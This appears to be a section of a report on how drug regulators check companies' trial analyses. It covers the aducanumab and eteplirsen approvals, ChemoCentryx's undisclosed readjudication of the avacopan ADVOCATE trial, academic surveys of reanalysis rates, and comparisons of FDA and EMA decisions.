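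The FDA had also helped Biogen analyse the data. A document released by the House Oversight Committee lists Massie among the FDA staff at the first meeting of a joint "workstream" in July 2019. Investigators for the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022) later criticised the collaboration. They counted at least 40 meetings in a year, while the FDA's official file for the drug documented five, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Massie's dissent mattered partly because a regulator that helps a company explain a failed trial finds it harder to judge the explanation afterwards.

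In November 2020 the FDA presented the evidence on aducanumab to 11 outside advisers. Ten voted that Study 302 could not serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, and one was uncertain. The advisers were more favorable to the claim that the drug affected the underlying disease process, with five voting yes and six uncertain.

The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on a different basis, its reduction of amyloid plaques. The agency used accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a marker reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, but requires the company to confirm that benefit in a further trial. The FDA had never asked its advisers whether the drug qualified for accelerated approval, and three of them resigned in protest.

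FDA staff ended up in three camps, as HHS OIG describes:

| Position | Who held it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Office of Biostatistics | The analysis departed from the plan, and no compelling link connected plaques to benefit |
| Accelerated approval | Directors of the drug center, its Office of New Drugs and its Office of Neuroscience | Fewer plaques were reasonably likely to mean a benefit, and a further trial would check |
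| Traditional approval | Clinical lead and Office of Clinical Pharmacology | The positive trial and other evidence were enough |

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, decided in 2022 to cover aducanumab only for patients in certain clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen said it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so nobody knows whether that trial would have supported Massie's view. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, showed a clinical benefit in its own confirmatory trial, and the FDA gave it traditional approval in 2023. The lecanemab result lends some support to the directors' view of the marker, but it cannot show that aducanumab worked.

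### Analyses outside the original plan

To see whether other accelerated approvals had been handled similarly, the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined the files of 24 of the 278 drugs that had received accelerated approval through the FDA's drug center by the end of 2021. It had concerns about three. For two of those, aducanumab and eteplirsen, the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. OIG did not judge whether any approval was correct.

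Eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. Its developer first sought approval on the grounds that patients moved better. The FDA decided this was not feasible and directed the company to a surrogate measure, the amount of the muscle protein dystrophin. Reviewers then found the initial data unreliable, so the company reanalysed them by another method with the FDA's help. The agency also asked for more analysis from a trial in progress. In this case the regulator steered the analysis away from the plan. The review team still thought the increase in dystrophin was too small to predict a benefit.

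Reviewers sometimes have to go beyond the planned analyses, and they usually do when they reread case summaries or test a company's excuse for a failed trial. An unplanned analysis is more dangerous when it is used to justify approval than when it only casts doubt on a result, because people who have seen the data can choose, even unintentionally, the endpoint that looks best. A reviewer who wrongly doubts a result can still delay a useful drug, but the company can respond with another trial before patients start taking it.

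HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define when a council of its senior officials must advise on an application. It suggested requiring this when reviewers rely on analyses outside the plan, when the review team disagrees, or when outside advisers raise serious concerns. The FDA refused, saying this would waste resources and could complicate later appeals, but it was willing to have the leaders of the relevant center advise instead. HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented on 18 May 2026.

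### When the regulator's own staff disagree

The FDA has a formal procedure for scientific disputes among its staff, in which a board reviews the case and the Commissioner makes the final decision. Staff used it for only one of the 24 drugs in the inspector general's sample, eteplirsen. The head of the drug center had decided to approve the drug over the review team's objections, and the director of the office that led the review challenged that decision. The Commissioner upheld the approval. Massie's objections to aducanumab never became a formal dispute, so a count of formal disputes would miss that well-known disagreement.

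Some of these conflicts arise because reviewers disagree about how far they should go in analysing a company's data. This was part of the reason for the FDA's internal split over RECORD, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010). A reviewer who sees the job as an investigation will open hundreds of case files, which a colleague who sees it as an assessment of the company's case may regard as overreach, particularly if the first reviewer is not blinded.

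After the aducanumab vote, FDA reviewers worked hard to rebut the panel's criticisms, citing data from two other amyloid drugs that the agency had not yet approved (Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*). The agency was more open at a later meeting on tofersen, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, where it presented the differing views of its statistical and clinical pharmacology teams before the vote, when outside advisers could make more use of them.

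### Why these cases cannot give a rate

All three disputes involved widely known drugs, and two were argued at public meetings. Journalists and congressional committees have little to pursue when reviewers routinely confirm a company's reading of the data. Disputed cases also leave out errors that the FDA's reviewers missed, as happened with avacopan, a drug for inflamed blood vessels.

HHS OIG chose ten of the 24 drugs in its sample because people it interviewed had named them as worrying. All three problem cases were among those ten, so the overall rate of 3 in 24 (12.5%) is not a reliable estimate for approvals in general. None of the 14 drugs it picked at random raised similar concerns, but with a random sample that small, the true share among the remaining drugs could still be as high as about 19% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). These figures measure how often an approval raised concerns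 about process. Estimating how often a reanalysis changes a result would require reanalysing a set of trials chosen without regard to whether anyone had disputed them.

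## The Tavneos trial and what the FDA's data review missed

Avacopan, sold as Tavneos, treats severe ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels and can destroy the kidneys or lungs. The FDA approved it in October 2021 based on one large trial, ADVOCATE. FDA reviewers had the trial's data and reproduced the main results. More than three years later, the agency learned that the drug's developer, ChemoCentryx, had analysed the trial twice and that avacopan had failed the most important test in the first analysis. The agency gave this account in its *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026), a letter sent on 27 April 2026 to Amgen, which had bought ChemoCentryx in 2022.

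### Two database locks in November 2019

ChemoCentryx randomly assigned 331 patients to avacopan or to a gradually reduced course of prednisone, a steroid. Everyone also took other drugs that suppress the immune system. Steroids control vasculitis but can cause diabetes, fractures and infections, so doctors wanted a drug that would let patients take less of them.

The trial had two main endpoints, remission at week 26 and sustained remission at week 52. Patients were in remission if they scored zero on a standard scale of disease activity and had taken no steroids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. Steroids taken for another condition, such as an allergic reaction, did not disqualify them. Sustained remission meant remission at both points with no relapse in between. Patients who were not assessed within a set period counted as not in remission.

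Applying these rules takes judgement. If a patient took prednisone for sore joints, for example, the soreness could have come from gout or vasculitis. A blinded adjudication committee therefore decided each patient's status.

Medpace, the contractor that managed the data, locked and unblinded the database on 5 November 2019, after its staff signed checklists confirming that the data were clean. Within two days it produced results for a few ChemoCentryx staff. At week 26, avacopan met the trial's standard for being no worse than prednisone. At week 52, 104 of 166 patients on avacopan (62.7%) were in sustained remission, against 90 of 164 on prednisone (54.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1025). The FDA says it told ChemoCentryx in 2016 that it would not consider approval unless avacopan beat the control treatment on this endpoint.

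Two ChemoCentryx employees who had seen the unblinded data then picked nine patients for readjudication, six on avacopan and three on prednisone. The committee's chair, who did not know which drug each patient had received, changed eight judgements about week 26 and five about week 52. All five week-52 changes moved avacopan patients from failure to sustained remission. Nobody asked the chair to reconsider the week-52 result of any prednisone patient. Two of those three patients had left the trial early, so they counted as failures anyway.

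Medpace locked the database again on 20 November and reran the analysis. Avacopan now had 109 sustained remissions and the p-value was 0.0132.

### Why the FDA's rerun matched

ChemoCentryx applied for approval in July 2020 and submitted only the second analysis. Amgen (2026) points out in its reply to the agency that the FDA's reviewers replicated that analysis. The replication was almost certain to succeed, because the new judgements had gone into the trial database before the second lock and the data behind the application already counted the five patients as successes. In the invented skin trial, the analyst found the five missing visits because the collected data and the analysis data disagreed, but there was no such disagreement in ADVOCATE.

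The reviewers did look closely at this type of patient. They asked how the committee had reached its decisions, why its scores differed from those of the trial's doctors, and when, why and at what dose patients had taken extra steroids. ChemoCentryx replied with each patient's remission status, and one reply, from September 2020, covered at least one of the nine. By the time outside advisers met in May 2021, the reviewers had sorted the extra steroid use by reason and listed examples of patients who counted as successes despite taking steroids. They were testing whether the final judgements were reasonable. Because ChemoCentryx had not disclosed the second round of judging, they had no reason to single out these nine patients or ask what the committee had first decided.

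FDA reviewers came closest to discovering the change on 9 December 2020, when they asked for the trial's "document finalization and unblinding dates". The statistical analysis plan differed from the original protocol, and they worried that someone had written it after seeing results. ChemoCentryx replied that the plan was final before the database freeze on 20 November 2019, but did not mention the earlier lock and unblinding on 5 November. Its trial report also gave only the 20 November date. The report disclosed minor errors in a secondary measure that staff had found after a lock, and included the original and revised tables, but it omitted the late correction that reversed the main result.

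Rereading the nine patients' files might not have raised concerns either. Most of the new judgements were defensible under the trial's rules, and an independent panel later agreed with four of the five that mattered at week 52. The problem was who had chosen the patients and what those people already knew, and medical records don't contain that information.

The application was contentious even without this information. The advisers voted 10 to 8 that the drug's benefits justified its risks, and the FDA's primary review team did not recommend approval. Two higher-ranking officials overruled the team, partly because the disease is rare and has few treatments. The FDA now says the division director would not have recommended approval if he had known about the first analysis.

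### How the first result came to light

Shareholders had sued ChemoCentryx for securities fraud in May 2021. On 29 May 2025, they filed with the court a report by their expert witness, Marc Walton, that described the first analysis and the choice of the nine patients. Walton also wrote that ChemoCentryx staff had confirmed, before sending the files to the chair, that changing the five avacopan patients would make the result significant.

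The FDA learned of the report and demanded an explanation from Amgen in July 2025. According to the agency, Amgen's answer confirmed the key facts. Amgen says it, too, had learned about the readjudication through the lawsuit. The court ruled for ChemoCentryx that August without addressing the alleged manipulation.

In January 2026 the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw avacopan voluntarily, and Amgen refused. In April the agency formally proposed withdrawal because there was no longer substantial evidence that the drug worked and because the application contained untrue statements. The proposal also described 76 cases of liver injury possibly or probably caused by avacopan, including eight deaths, but did not cite safety as a separate ground for withdrawal.

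### Amgen's defence

Amgen argues that the readjudication corrected mistakes. It says the committee wrongly counted steroids for other conditions against six of the nine patients, treated three as missing although they had seen a doctor within the permitted period, and relied on a data-entry error for one result (one patient had two of these problems). Nobody altered the underlying medical data, and the chair remained blinded. A plan signed the day before unblinding had authorised named staff to check the results for completeness and consistency.

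Amgen's best evidence predates the unblinding. In October 2019, Medpace sent ChemoCentryx's chief medical officer a list of patients who had taken steroids for other conditions. The list included four of the nine, and he agreed that they could count as in remission, but nobody sent them back to the committee at the time. Knowledge of the results cannot explain his judgment on those four. Of the five patients whose week-52 result changed, only two were among them. The FDA accepts that the change for a third patient corrected a manual error. The chief medical officer had called a fourth a non-responder at a blinded meeting in October, and changed his mind only after unblinding.

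The two sides also disagree about the committee's rules. The FDA cites a ban on entering changes after database lock. Amgen replies that the rules let the company raise questions that could lead to readjudication, and that the ban on reviews after unblinding covered only lists of disease scores.

Amgen is right that the FDA has accepted readjudicated results before. For the osteoporosis drug abaloparatide, specialists judged every fracture again after the database lock because staff had found discrepancies. For the heart drug Entresto, the FDA asked for a new committee to reassess all 566 heart-failure events that the first committee had rejected. FDA clinicians did their own readjudication for DefenCath, which prevents infections from dialysis catheters. Judging events again after a lock can therefore be legitimate, but in each of these cases the new judges covered a whole class of events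 and the FDA knew about it. ChemoCentryx chose nine patients after a failed result and did not tell the agency.

Amgen then paid for a more rigorous test. Specialists at the Duke Clinical Research Institute, which had also readjudicated the rosiglitazone trial, judged all the patients again without knowing their treatments or the earlier decisions. The table compares the three sets of results for week 52. The differences are adjusted for patient type, and the p-values are two-sided.

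| Version | Avacopan | Prednisone | Adjusted difference (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lock, 5 November 2019 | 104 of 166 | 90 of 164 | 8.4 points (−1.7 to 18.5) | 0.1025 |
| Second lock, 20 November 2019 | 109 of 166 | 90 of 164 | 12.5 points (2.6 to 22.3) | 0.0132 |
| Duke, 2026 | 102 of 166 | 86 of 164 | 9.8 points (−0.3 to 19.9) | 0.056 |

Duke's result just missed statistical significance, by a single patient according to Amgen. The company notes that the FDA approved the blood-clot drug betrixaban with a p-value of 0.054. It also says that avacopan was no worse than prednisone in every version of the analysis, and that the typical patient on avacopan took over 80% less steroid. Amgen considers this reduction a real benefit and says later studies of patients in ordinary care support that view.

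Duke's counts also show why the choice of patients mattered. Its specialists agreed with four of ChemoCentryx's five changes at week 52, but still found two fewer sustained remissions on avacopan than the committee had at the first lock. They must therefore have found six fewer among the other 161 avacopan patients. They also found four fewer on prednisone than the committee had. Some of these differences are surely reasonable disagreements between doctors, but a search limited to patients whose results could help the drug would have missed any wrongly counted as successes.

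Another of Amgen's analyses is weaker than it looks. With the five disputed patients excluded, avacopan is still superior, with a two-sided p-value of 0.026. All five had counted as failures at the first lock, so excluding them raises the drug's success rate from 62.7% to 64.6% without adding any successes.

The FDA says no further readjudication can rescue the trial, because each new analysis is another chance for a false positive. Amgen's statistician, Robert Gibbons, replies that the endpoint and the test stayed the same, so the usual problem of multiple tests does not arise. This is a fair defence of Duke's work, which covered everyone and could have hurt Amgen's case. It is much less convincing for the 2019 readjudication, because a company that looks for errors only after a failure gets a second chance to succeed but never risks overturning a success.

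Amgen also denies that the application contained an untrue statement. ChemoCentryx locked the database on 20 November, and the analysis plan was final by 29 October, before either lock, so its answer to the FDA's question was literally correct. The guidance calling for companies to report changes made after unblinding took effect in the US only in 2025. Amgen concedes that ChemoCentryx's omission of the readjudication from the application was "unfortunate" and that Amgen would have handled the matter differently. Whether or not the omission makes the application untrue in law, reviewers plainly needed to know about the first result to judge whether they could rely on the application.

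### Decisions in other countries and the US

The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted its article on the trial on 29 June 2026. Amgen responded that it respected journals' role in peer review (The Jerusalem Post, *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*). In early August the European Union revoked the drug's authorisation. European regulators cited "serious breaches" of the trial's protocol (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*).

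At the end of August, British patient groups were preparing for a possible withdrawal (Wexler, *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*). On 1 September, the UK regulator announced that it had finished reassessing the drug's benefits and risks (MHRA (2026)). Canada asked for more evidence in July and then found it insufficient. Avacopan will leave the Canadian market, with supplies for existing patients until 22 May 2027 (Health Canada, *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*).

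Avacopan stays on sale in the United States until Amgen removes it or the FDA Commissioner orders its removal (FDA, *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*). Amgen has asked the agency to drop its proposal to withdraw approval or hold a hearing before outside advisers. The FDA received 143 public comments, and as of 24 September a patient group was still requesting a public hearing (Vasculitis Foundation, 2026).

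### Records that would have exposed the change

The simplest safeguard would have been a copy of the dataset from the first lock. A reviewer could have run the same program on both versions and obtained 0.1025 from one and 0.0132 from the other. A patient-by-patient comparison would then have listed the 13 changed judgements. These checks would have taken far less work than reassessing 331 patients, and they would have required no clinical judgement.

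The reviewer has to know that an earlier version exists, though, and a company that leaves out an analysis can leave out a dataset too. Regulators could routinely require every locked version, preferably straight from the contractor. Medpace had completed forms for the lock and the unblinding on 5 November, so the evidence also existed outside ChemoCentryx's files. A contractor still depends on the company for its fees, but the company would need the contractor's help to conceal a version.

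A change log would have helped in a different way. It should give the old and new values of each altered judgement, the time, the reason and the name of the person who made the change. Amgen says much of this information was always available, because the chair's revised forms went into the trial's master file, an archive that regulators can inspect. But the FDA's reviewers were working from the application, and even an inspector who opened the archive would have needed the date of the first unblinding to see why a form revised in mid-November mattered. A log may also name only the person who entered a change. To find out who had picked the nine patients, a reviewer would need to know who requested each change and who could see the treatment assignments at the time, and the FDA ended up asking Amgen for emails.

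The third useful record, for AI evaluations as well as drug trials, is a list of every analysis anyone ran, with the time, data version and result. For ADVOCATE, it would have included the week-52 tables of 7 November 2019, which showed that avacopan had failed. It might also have included the check Walton described, in which staff worked out how five more successes would affect the result. But anyone with the first table could have done that calculation on a private computer, outside any official log. The list is therefore most reliable for formal analyses, and a reviewer can check it for completeness against the contractor's lock forms and dated tables.

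## How often reanalysis changes the conclusions of published trials

The disputes over celecoxib, rosiglitazone, aducanumab and avacopan show how a company's reading of its data can go wrong, but not how often this happens. Academic researchers have tried to measure the rate for trials published in medical journals. About a third of reanalyses changed the conclusion in one survey, while almost none did in several others.

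### Reanalyses that someone chose to publish

The higher figure comes from Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues (2014), in *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data*. They searched the medical database MEDLINE, from its beginning to March 2014, for articles that reanalysed patient-level data from a published randomised trial and tested the same hypothesis. They found 36 such articles, containing 37 reanalyses. Thirteen of the 37 (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original about which patients doctors should treat, or how many. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) is 22% to 51%.

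Of the 13 reanalyses that changed a trial's conclusions, nine implied that doctors should treat more patients, three that they should treat different patients, and one that they should treat fewer. This pattern may be related to who did the work, since only five of the 37 reanalyses in the sample had authors who were entirely independent of the original team. The sample is therefore weak evidence of what outsiders find when they check a trial.

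Most of the reanalyses also did more than repeat the original calculations. Eighteen used different statistical methods, and 12 defined or measured the outcome differently. Four reanalyses reversed the direction of the treatment's effect, two changed its size and four changed whether it was statistically significant. At most ten reanalyses therefore changed the result in one of these ways, so in at least three of the 13 cases the reanalysts drew a new conclusion from much the same result.

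### Trials whose authors had promised to share data

Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, started from trials rather than reanalyses. The BMJ and PLOS Medicine had made data sharing a condition of publishing a trial, and the team requested data from the 37 trials they identified as covered by these rules. They received usable data for 17 (46%, with a 95% interval of 30% to 62%). Seven groups of authors never answered and six refused, none of them citing patients' privacy.

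One researcher then repeated each trial's main analysis exactly as the article described it. Fourteen of the 17 trials reproduced fully (82%, 59% to 94%). In one of the other three, the original authors had counted repeated events in the same patient as if they were unrelated. In the second, the team's effect estimates differed somewhat from the published ones, and one of its four analyses included one more patient. Neither problem affected the conclusion. The article on the third trial explained its methods too poorly for anyone to repeat them.

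Ebrahim's 35% should therefore be compared with zero, because the conclusion changed in none of the 16 trials that the team could check. With so few trials, the 95% interval still reaches 19%. The 18% figure is not comparable because it is the share of trials whose results could not be fully reproduced.

Researchers in later surveys had even more trouble getting data. Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, sought data from 130 trials and received it for four. Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, drew 62 trials at random from the main studies behind drugs that the EU approved between 2017 and 2019. They obtained data for ten, after a median wait of 253 days. Of the 52 trials whose data they did not obtain,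 40 belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy.

The newest rate comes from an unfinished project on trials that companies list on data-sharing platforms. Naudet, who withdrew the project's data requests in early 2024, reports in *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research* that the first analyst had reproduced 18 of 21 trials (86%, with a 95% interval of 65% to 95%). A second statistician had not yet checked the other three, so the analyst's mistakes may explain some of those failures.

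| Trials | Sought | Reanalysed | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The BMJ and PLOS Medicine, 2013–2016 | 37 | 17 | 16, and one that nobody could check |
| Ten surgical journals | 130 | 4 | 4 |
| Main studies behind EU approvals, 2017–2019 | 62 | 10 | 10 |
| Company data-sharing platforms (unfinished) | 62 | 21 | 18, with three awaiting a second check |

In the three finished surveys, reanalysis did not change the conclusions of any of the 30 trials that researchers could check. Those trials were not a random sample, but if they had been, the 95% interval for the share of trials whose conclusions change would run from zero to 11%. Naudet worked on all the surveys in the table, so they share many methods.

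A result can be reproduced even when the original analysis was flawed. One of the four surgical trials had outcome data for only 88 of its 203 patients. The original analysis ignored the rest, and Bergeat's team got the same answer by doing the same. Siebert's team reproduced the results of a trial of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression, whose protocol allowed a test of the lower dose only if the higher dose succeeded. The higher dose failed, but the article still reported a p-value of 0.027 for the lower dose and described the study as supportive evidence for the drug.

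### Why the surveys disagree

Ebrahim and colleagues counted only published reanalyses. Researchers are more likely to reanalyze a trial they already doubt, and surprising results are easier to publish, so the share of published reanalyses that change a conclusion can be higher than the share across all trials. Suppose a careful reanalysis would change the conclusions of 50 of 1,000 trials (5%). If researchers publish reanalyses of 13 of those 50 trials and only 24 of the other 950, a survey of the literature will find that 13 of 37 reanalyses (35%) changed the conclusion, which is seven times the true rate.

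Naudet's surveys, by contrast, probably understate how often reanalysis changes a trial's conclusions. Authors who are confident in their results may be more willing to share their data, as Naudet and colleagues acknowledge. In their first survey, 20 trials supplied no usable data. If reanalysis would have changed the conclusions of a quarter of those, the rate among all the checkable trials would have been 5 in 36, or 14%, but the team would still have observed no changes.

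The two groups also did different kinds of reanalysis. The reanalyses in Ebrahim's sample mostly used new methods or definitions, while the 2018 survey was close to pure recomputation. Almost all the datasets Naudet's team received were cleaned, coded and ready to analyse, and the team thought this left little chance of a different conclusion. Siebert's analyst had more freedom and worked from the protocol and the data without seeing the company's analysis plan, code or results. Five of the ten trials needed an extra check before the team accepted that the results agreed. In one, the analyst had wrongly included six patients who were never randomised.

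Results can vary much more when the reanalyst also has to assemble the dataset. *Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (ACS-NSQIP) arthroplasty studies* covers 11 studies of joint replacement that used a surgical registry. The conclusions of seven changed, and in one the number of patients differed from the original by almost half. These studies were observational, so their results depend heavily on which patients the researchers include and what they adjust for, and the rate does not apply to randomised trials. However, it suggests that much of the risk lies in the steps before the final dataset, which the surveys of trials hardly examined.

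Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, quote a figure of 56% next to Ebrahim's 35%. But *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* explains that the 56% comes from comparing intensive care trials with other trials of the same practices, not from reanalyzing the same data.

### Study 329 and the case report forms

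The reanalysis of Study 329, the trial of paroxetine in depressed adolescents, drew on rawer records than any of these surveys. It also shows what a reviewer can learn from the dataset and what appears only in the case report forms.

The participants took paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) analysed the benefits according to the company's protocol. On a depression scale that runs from 0 to 52, scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the four points defined in the protocol as clinically meaningful. The only significant results in the 2001 article were for four outcomes that were not in the protocol. The company's trial report attributed those outcomes to an analysis plan written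 about two months before unblinding. Le Noury's team repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never saw it.

A reviewer could have discovered all of this from the protocol and the patient-level data, but finding the harms required the case report forms. After negotiation, GSK posted about 77,000 pages of these forms on a website that the team could read only remotely. The researchers relabelled events from the forms and reported a clinically significant increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine. Mislabelling extended beyond this trial. *Duty to Warn* cites a study of company reports on four antidepressants, including paroxetine, in which some events carried labels such as "worsening depression" although the narratives clearly described suicide attempts.

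Study 329 can't show how often reanalysis changes a trial's conclusions, because the reanalysis team chose a trial that people already believed was misreported. The journal that published the original article did not attach a warning to it until September 2025, ten years after the reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

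### Many teams, one dataset

Two competent analysts can draw different conclusions from the same data without either making a mistake. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Much of the spread came from defensible choices, such as which other facts about the players to adjust for.

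A randomised trial with a detailed plan leaves far less room for reanalysis to change the conclusions. Burgwinkel and colleagues gave five teams of doctoral students the data from a German trial that had added the drug oxaliplatin to standard treatment for rectal cancer. The teams had to reproduce the published results without the original code or analysis plan. Most reproduced the main finding on how long patients survived without the disease returning. Two teams also tried other versions of the statistical model and got very similar estimates.

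The remaining differences were mostly clerical. The original analysis had used 19 records on local recurrence that were missing from the shared data. Some subgroup results matched only after the students moved the boundary between two age groups by a year, because the article had described the groups wrongly. One team chose the wrong variables and so could not reproduce one of the sample sizes.

The two experiments differed partly in their instructions. The students were trying to reproduce a known result, while the teams analyzing football data had an open question and observational data. A regulator's reviewer may do either kind of work. Rerunning the planned analysis should give nearly the same number whoever does it, so a mismatch deserves an explanation. A different number from a different method is much weaker evidence that the company did something wrong.

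### When the reanalyst wants a result

This freedom can also be abused. Christakis and Zimmerman objected in *Rethinking Reanalysis* (2013) that people who reanalyse trials have motives too, and can search for the result they want. The reanalysis of Study 329 shows why the objection is reasonable. David Healy, who worked on its analysis of harms, had been an expert witness against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine. A law firm had paid another author, Jon Jureidini, to analyse company documents for a class action over the trial.

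The usual remedy is to fix the reanalysis plan in advance. Le Noury's team sent theirs to GSK in October 2013, and the company approved it that December. They followed the original protocol where they could, including its method of filling in missing values, which statisticians now regard as inferior. They added a newer method only for comparison, at the request of the journal's reviewers. This left them little room to engineer a negative result on benefits. They had more room in the analysis of harms, because the protocol had not specified a dictionary for coding events and somebody had to decide what each form described. For that kind of judgement, blinding the people who read the forms matters more than having a plan.

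A plan is also a weaker safeguard if its author already knows the results, as anyone who had read the 2001 article did. Siebert's team therefore divided the work. One researcher gathered the documents, a second analysed the data without seeing any report of the trial, and two who had not done the analysis compared the answers. The second researcher still knew that the EU had approved the drugs, and could guess that most of the trials had succeeded.

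Sometimes the two sides disagree about which analysis plan applies. PACE was a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, including cognitive behavioural therapy and graded exercise. Critics reanalysed it using the scoring in a preliminary plan and reported that the treatments had no effect. In *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the trial's investigators reply that a later, approved plan had replaced that scoring, and that the critics had no clear plan of their own and left out one of the four treatment groups. They add that both treatments still beat the comparison until the critics corrected for multiple tests by multiplying the p-values by five or six. The investigators thought multiplying by two was appropriate. A p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.04 when multiplied by two, but at least 0.10 when multiplied by five or six. The investigators were defending their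 own work, so their account needs as much caution as the critics'. Readers can still see which choice produced the disagreement, because both sides had access to data and stated their methods.

### What the surveys imply for drug review

None of these researchers sampled applications to a regulator. Siebert's ten trials come closest, but they all supported drugs that the EU had approved, so they couldn't include a trial whose weaknesses had caused an application to fail. The FDA also receives data that a company would refuse to give an outsider. Both facts suggest that reviewers would find more problems than Siebert did. But a company that expects the FDA to rerun its programs has a good reason to correct simple errors first.

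A reasonable guess is that recomputing a trial's main result from cleaned data changes the conclusion in fewer than one application in ten, and perhaps far fewer. There is no comparable estimate for reanalysis with other defensible methods. Ebrahim's 35% is probably too high because of how those reanalyses came about. Most of the changed conclusions also favoured wider treatment, whereas regulators worry more about trials that make a drug look better than it is. For readjudication, there are only individual cases. The surveys of trials checked main outcomes but not side effects, where Study 329 had its most serious errors.

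A low rate can still justify the work. If recomputation changed the conclusion for 2% of drugs, an agency that reviewed 50 a year would catch one. Burgwinkel and colleagues give the example of a trial, published in 2018, which reported that a self-management programme helped people with chronic lung disease. The authors retracted the article ten months later, after discovering during another analysis that a coding error had swapped the two groups and that the programme had actually done harm.

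## Regulators with and without patient-level data

The FDA and the EMA allow a rough comparison of drug review with and without patient-level data. Companies often send both agencies the same trials, but the FDA routinely receives the datasets, while the EMA mostly works from reports and summaries. If reanalysis often changed the outcome, the two agencies should often disagree about which drugs to approve.

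### How often the FDA and EMA agree

The FDA and EMA seldom disagree on new drug applications. Kashoki and colleagues (2020), officials from both agencies, examined 107 applications in *A comparison of EMA and FDA decisions for new drug marketing applications 2014-2016*. The agencies made the same initial decision on 91% of them, and agreement rose to 98% after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a second look. FDAnews' *FDA and EMA on the Same Page for Most Drug Approval Decisions* also reports the 98% figure.

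RAPS counts eight drugs that EMA approved but the FDA at first declined, and only one, the cancer drug ixazomib, that the FDA approved but EMA at first did not. In the end, EMA had approved two drugs that the FDA had not, corifollitropin alfa for fertility treatment and ataluren for Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

The agency with the datasets was therefore more likely to refuse a drug at first. Reanalysis could explain this if it exposed weaknesses, but there are other possible explanations. According to Citeline's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions*, the agencies mostly disagreed because they drew different conclusions about efficacy from the same data, or because the company had sent them different data. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *EMA, FDA Analysis Shows High Degree of Alignment in Drug Approvals* notes that more companies applied to the FDA first, so EMA may sometimes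 have had later results. Crediting reanalysis would require tracing each of the eight refusals to a finding that was in the datasets but not in the company's report. Kashoki and colleagues worked mostly from the agencies' public assessments, and the FDA's published reviews don't reliably show what its statisticians reran.

### Why high agreement is weak evidence against reanalysis

Some of the agreement is expected by chance, because regulators approve most of the applications they decide on. If two agencies each independently approved 95% of applications at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). If each approved 99%, they would agree 98% of the time. Real agencies read the applications, but a high rate of agreement would be likely even if one read them much more closely than the other.

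EMA also benefits from the FDA's checks. When a company corrects an error because the FDA will check its data, the error usually disappears from the European application too. The comparison therefore can't show how good European applications would be if no regulator reran the analyses.

The two agencies have joint expert groups on subjects such as biostatistics, cancer drugs and the inspection of trial sites. EMA thinks these groups may have brought the agencies' scientific approaches closer, although the groups do not make joint decisions.

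Approval is also a crude measure of what a reanalysis can change. The FDA's analysis of the celecoxib trial affected the warning on the label, but the drug stayed on the market. *FDA first to global follow-on* compares the FDA's expedited approvals of cancer drugs with later approvals of the same drugs elsewhere. In 19 of 28 cases (68%), EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis, and counting approvals alone would miss those differences.

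Both agencies can also be wrong together. Avacopan won approval in both the US and the EU despite its undisclosed first analysis.

Access to data doesn't settle the decision either, as the aducanumab case shows. The EMA concluded that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. According to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, the agency was concerned about brain abnormalities on scans, inconsistent analyses done after the fact, and weak evidence that removing amyloid helps patients. The FDA's leaders were more willing to rely on amyloid as a marker, and more detailed data would not have resolved that disagreement.

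A study of this size could not detect a modest effect of reanalysis. If reanalysis changed the decision on 2% of applications, it would affect about two of the 107 drugs, and nobody could distinguish those two from disagreements with other causes.

### EMA's pilot

EMA could learn more by giving its own assessors patient-level data, and in September 2022 it began a pilot to do so. It planned to include about ten applications over two to three years. Companies volunteered their data, and the national teams that lead EMA's assessments volunteered to take part. The analysts could examine benefits and harms, model how the body handles a drug and how its effects depend on the dose, or look for trial sites to inspect. EMA also wanted to try three ways of staffing the work, with the national teams, its own employees or a contractor.

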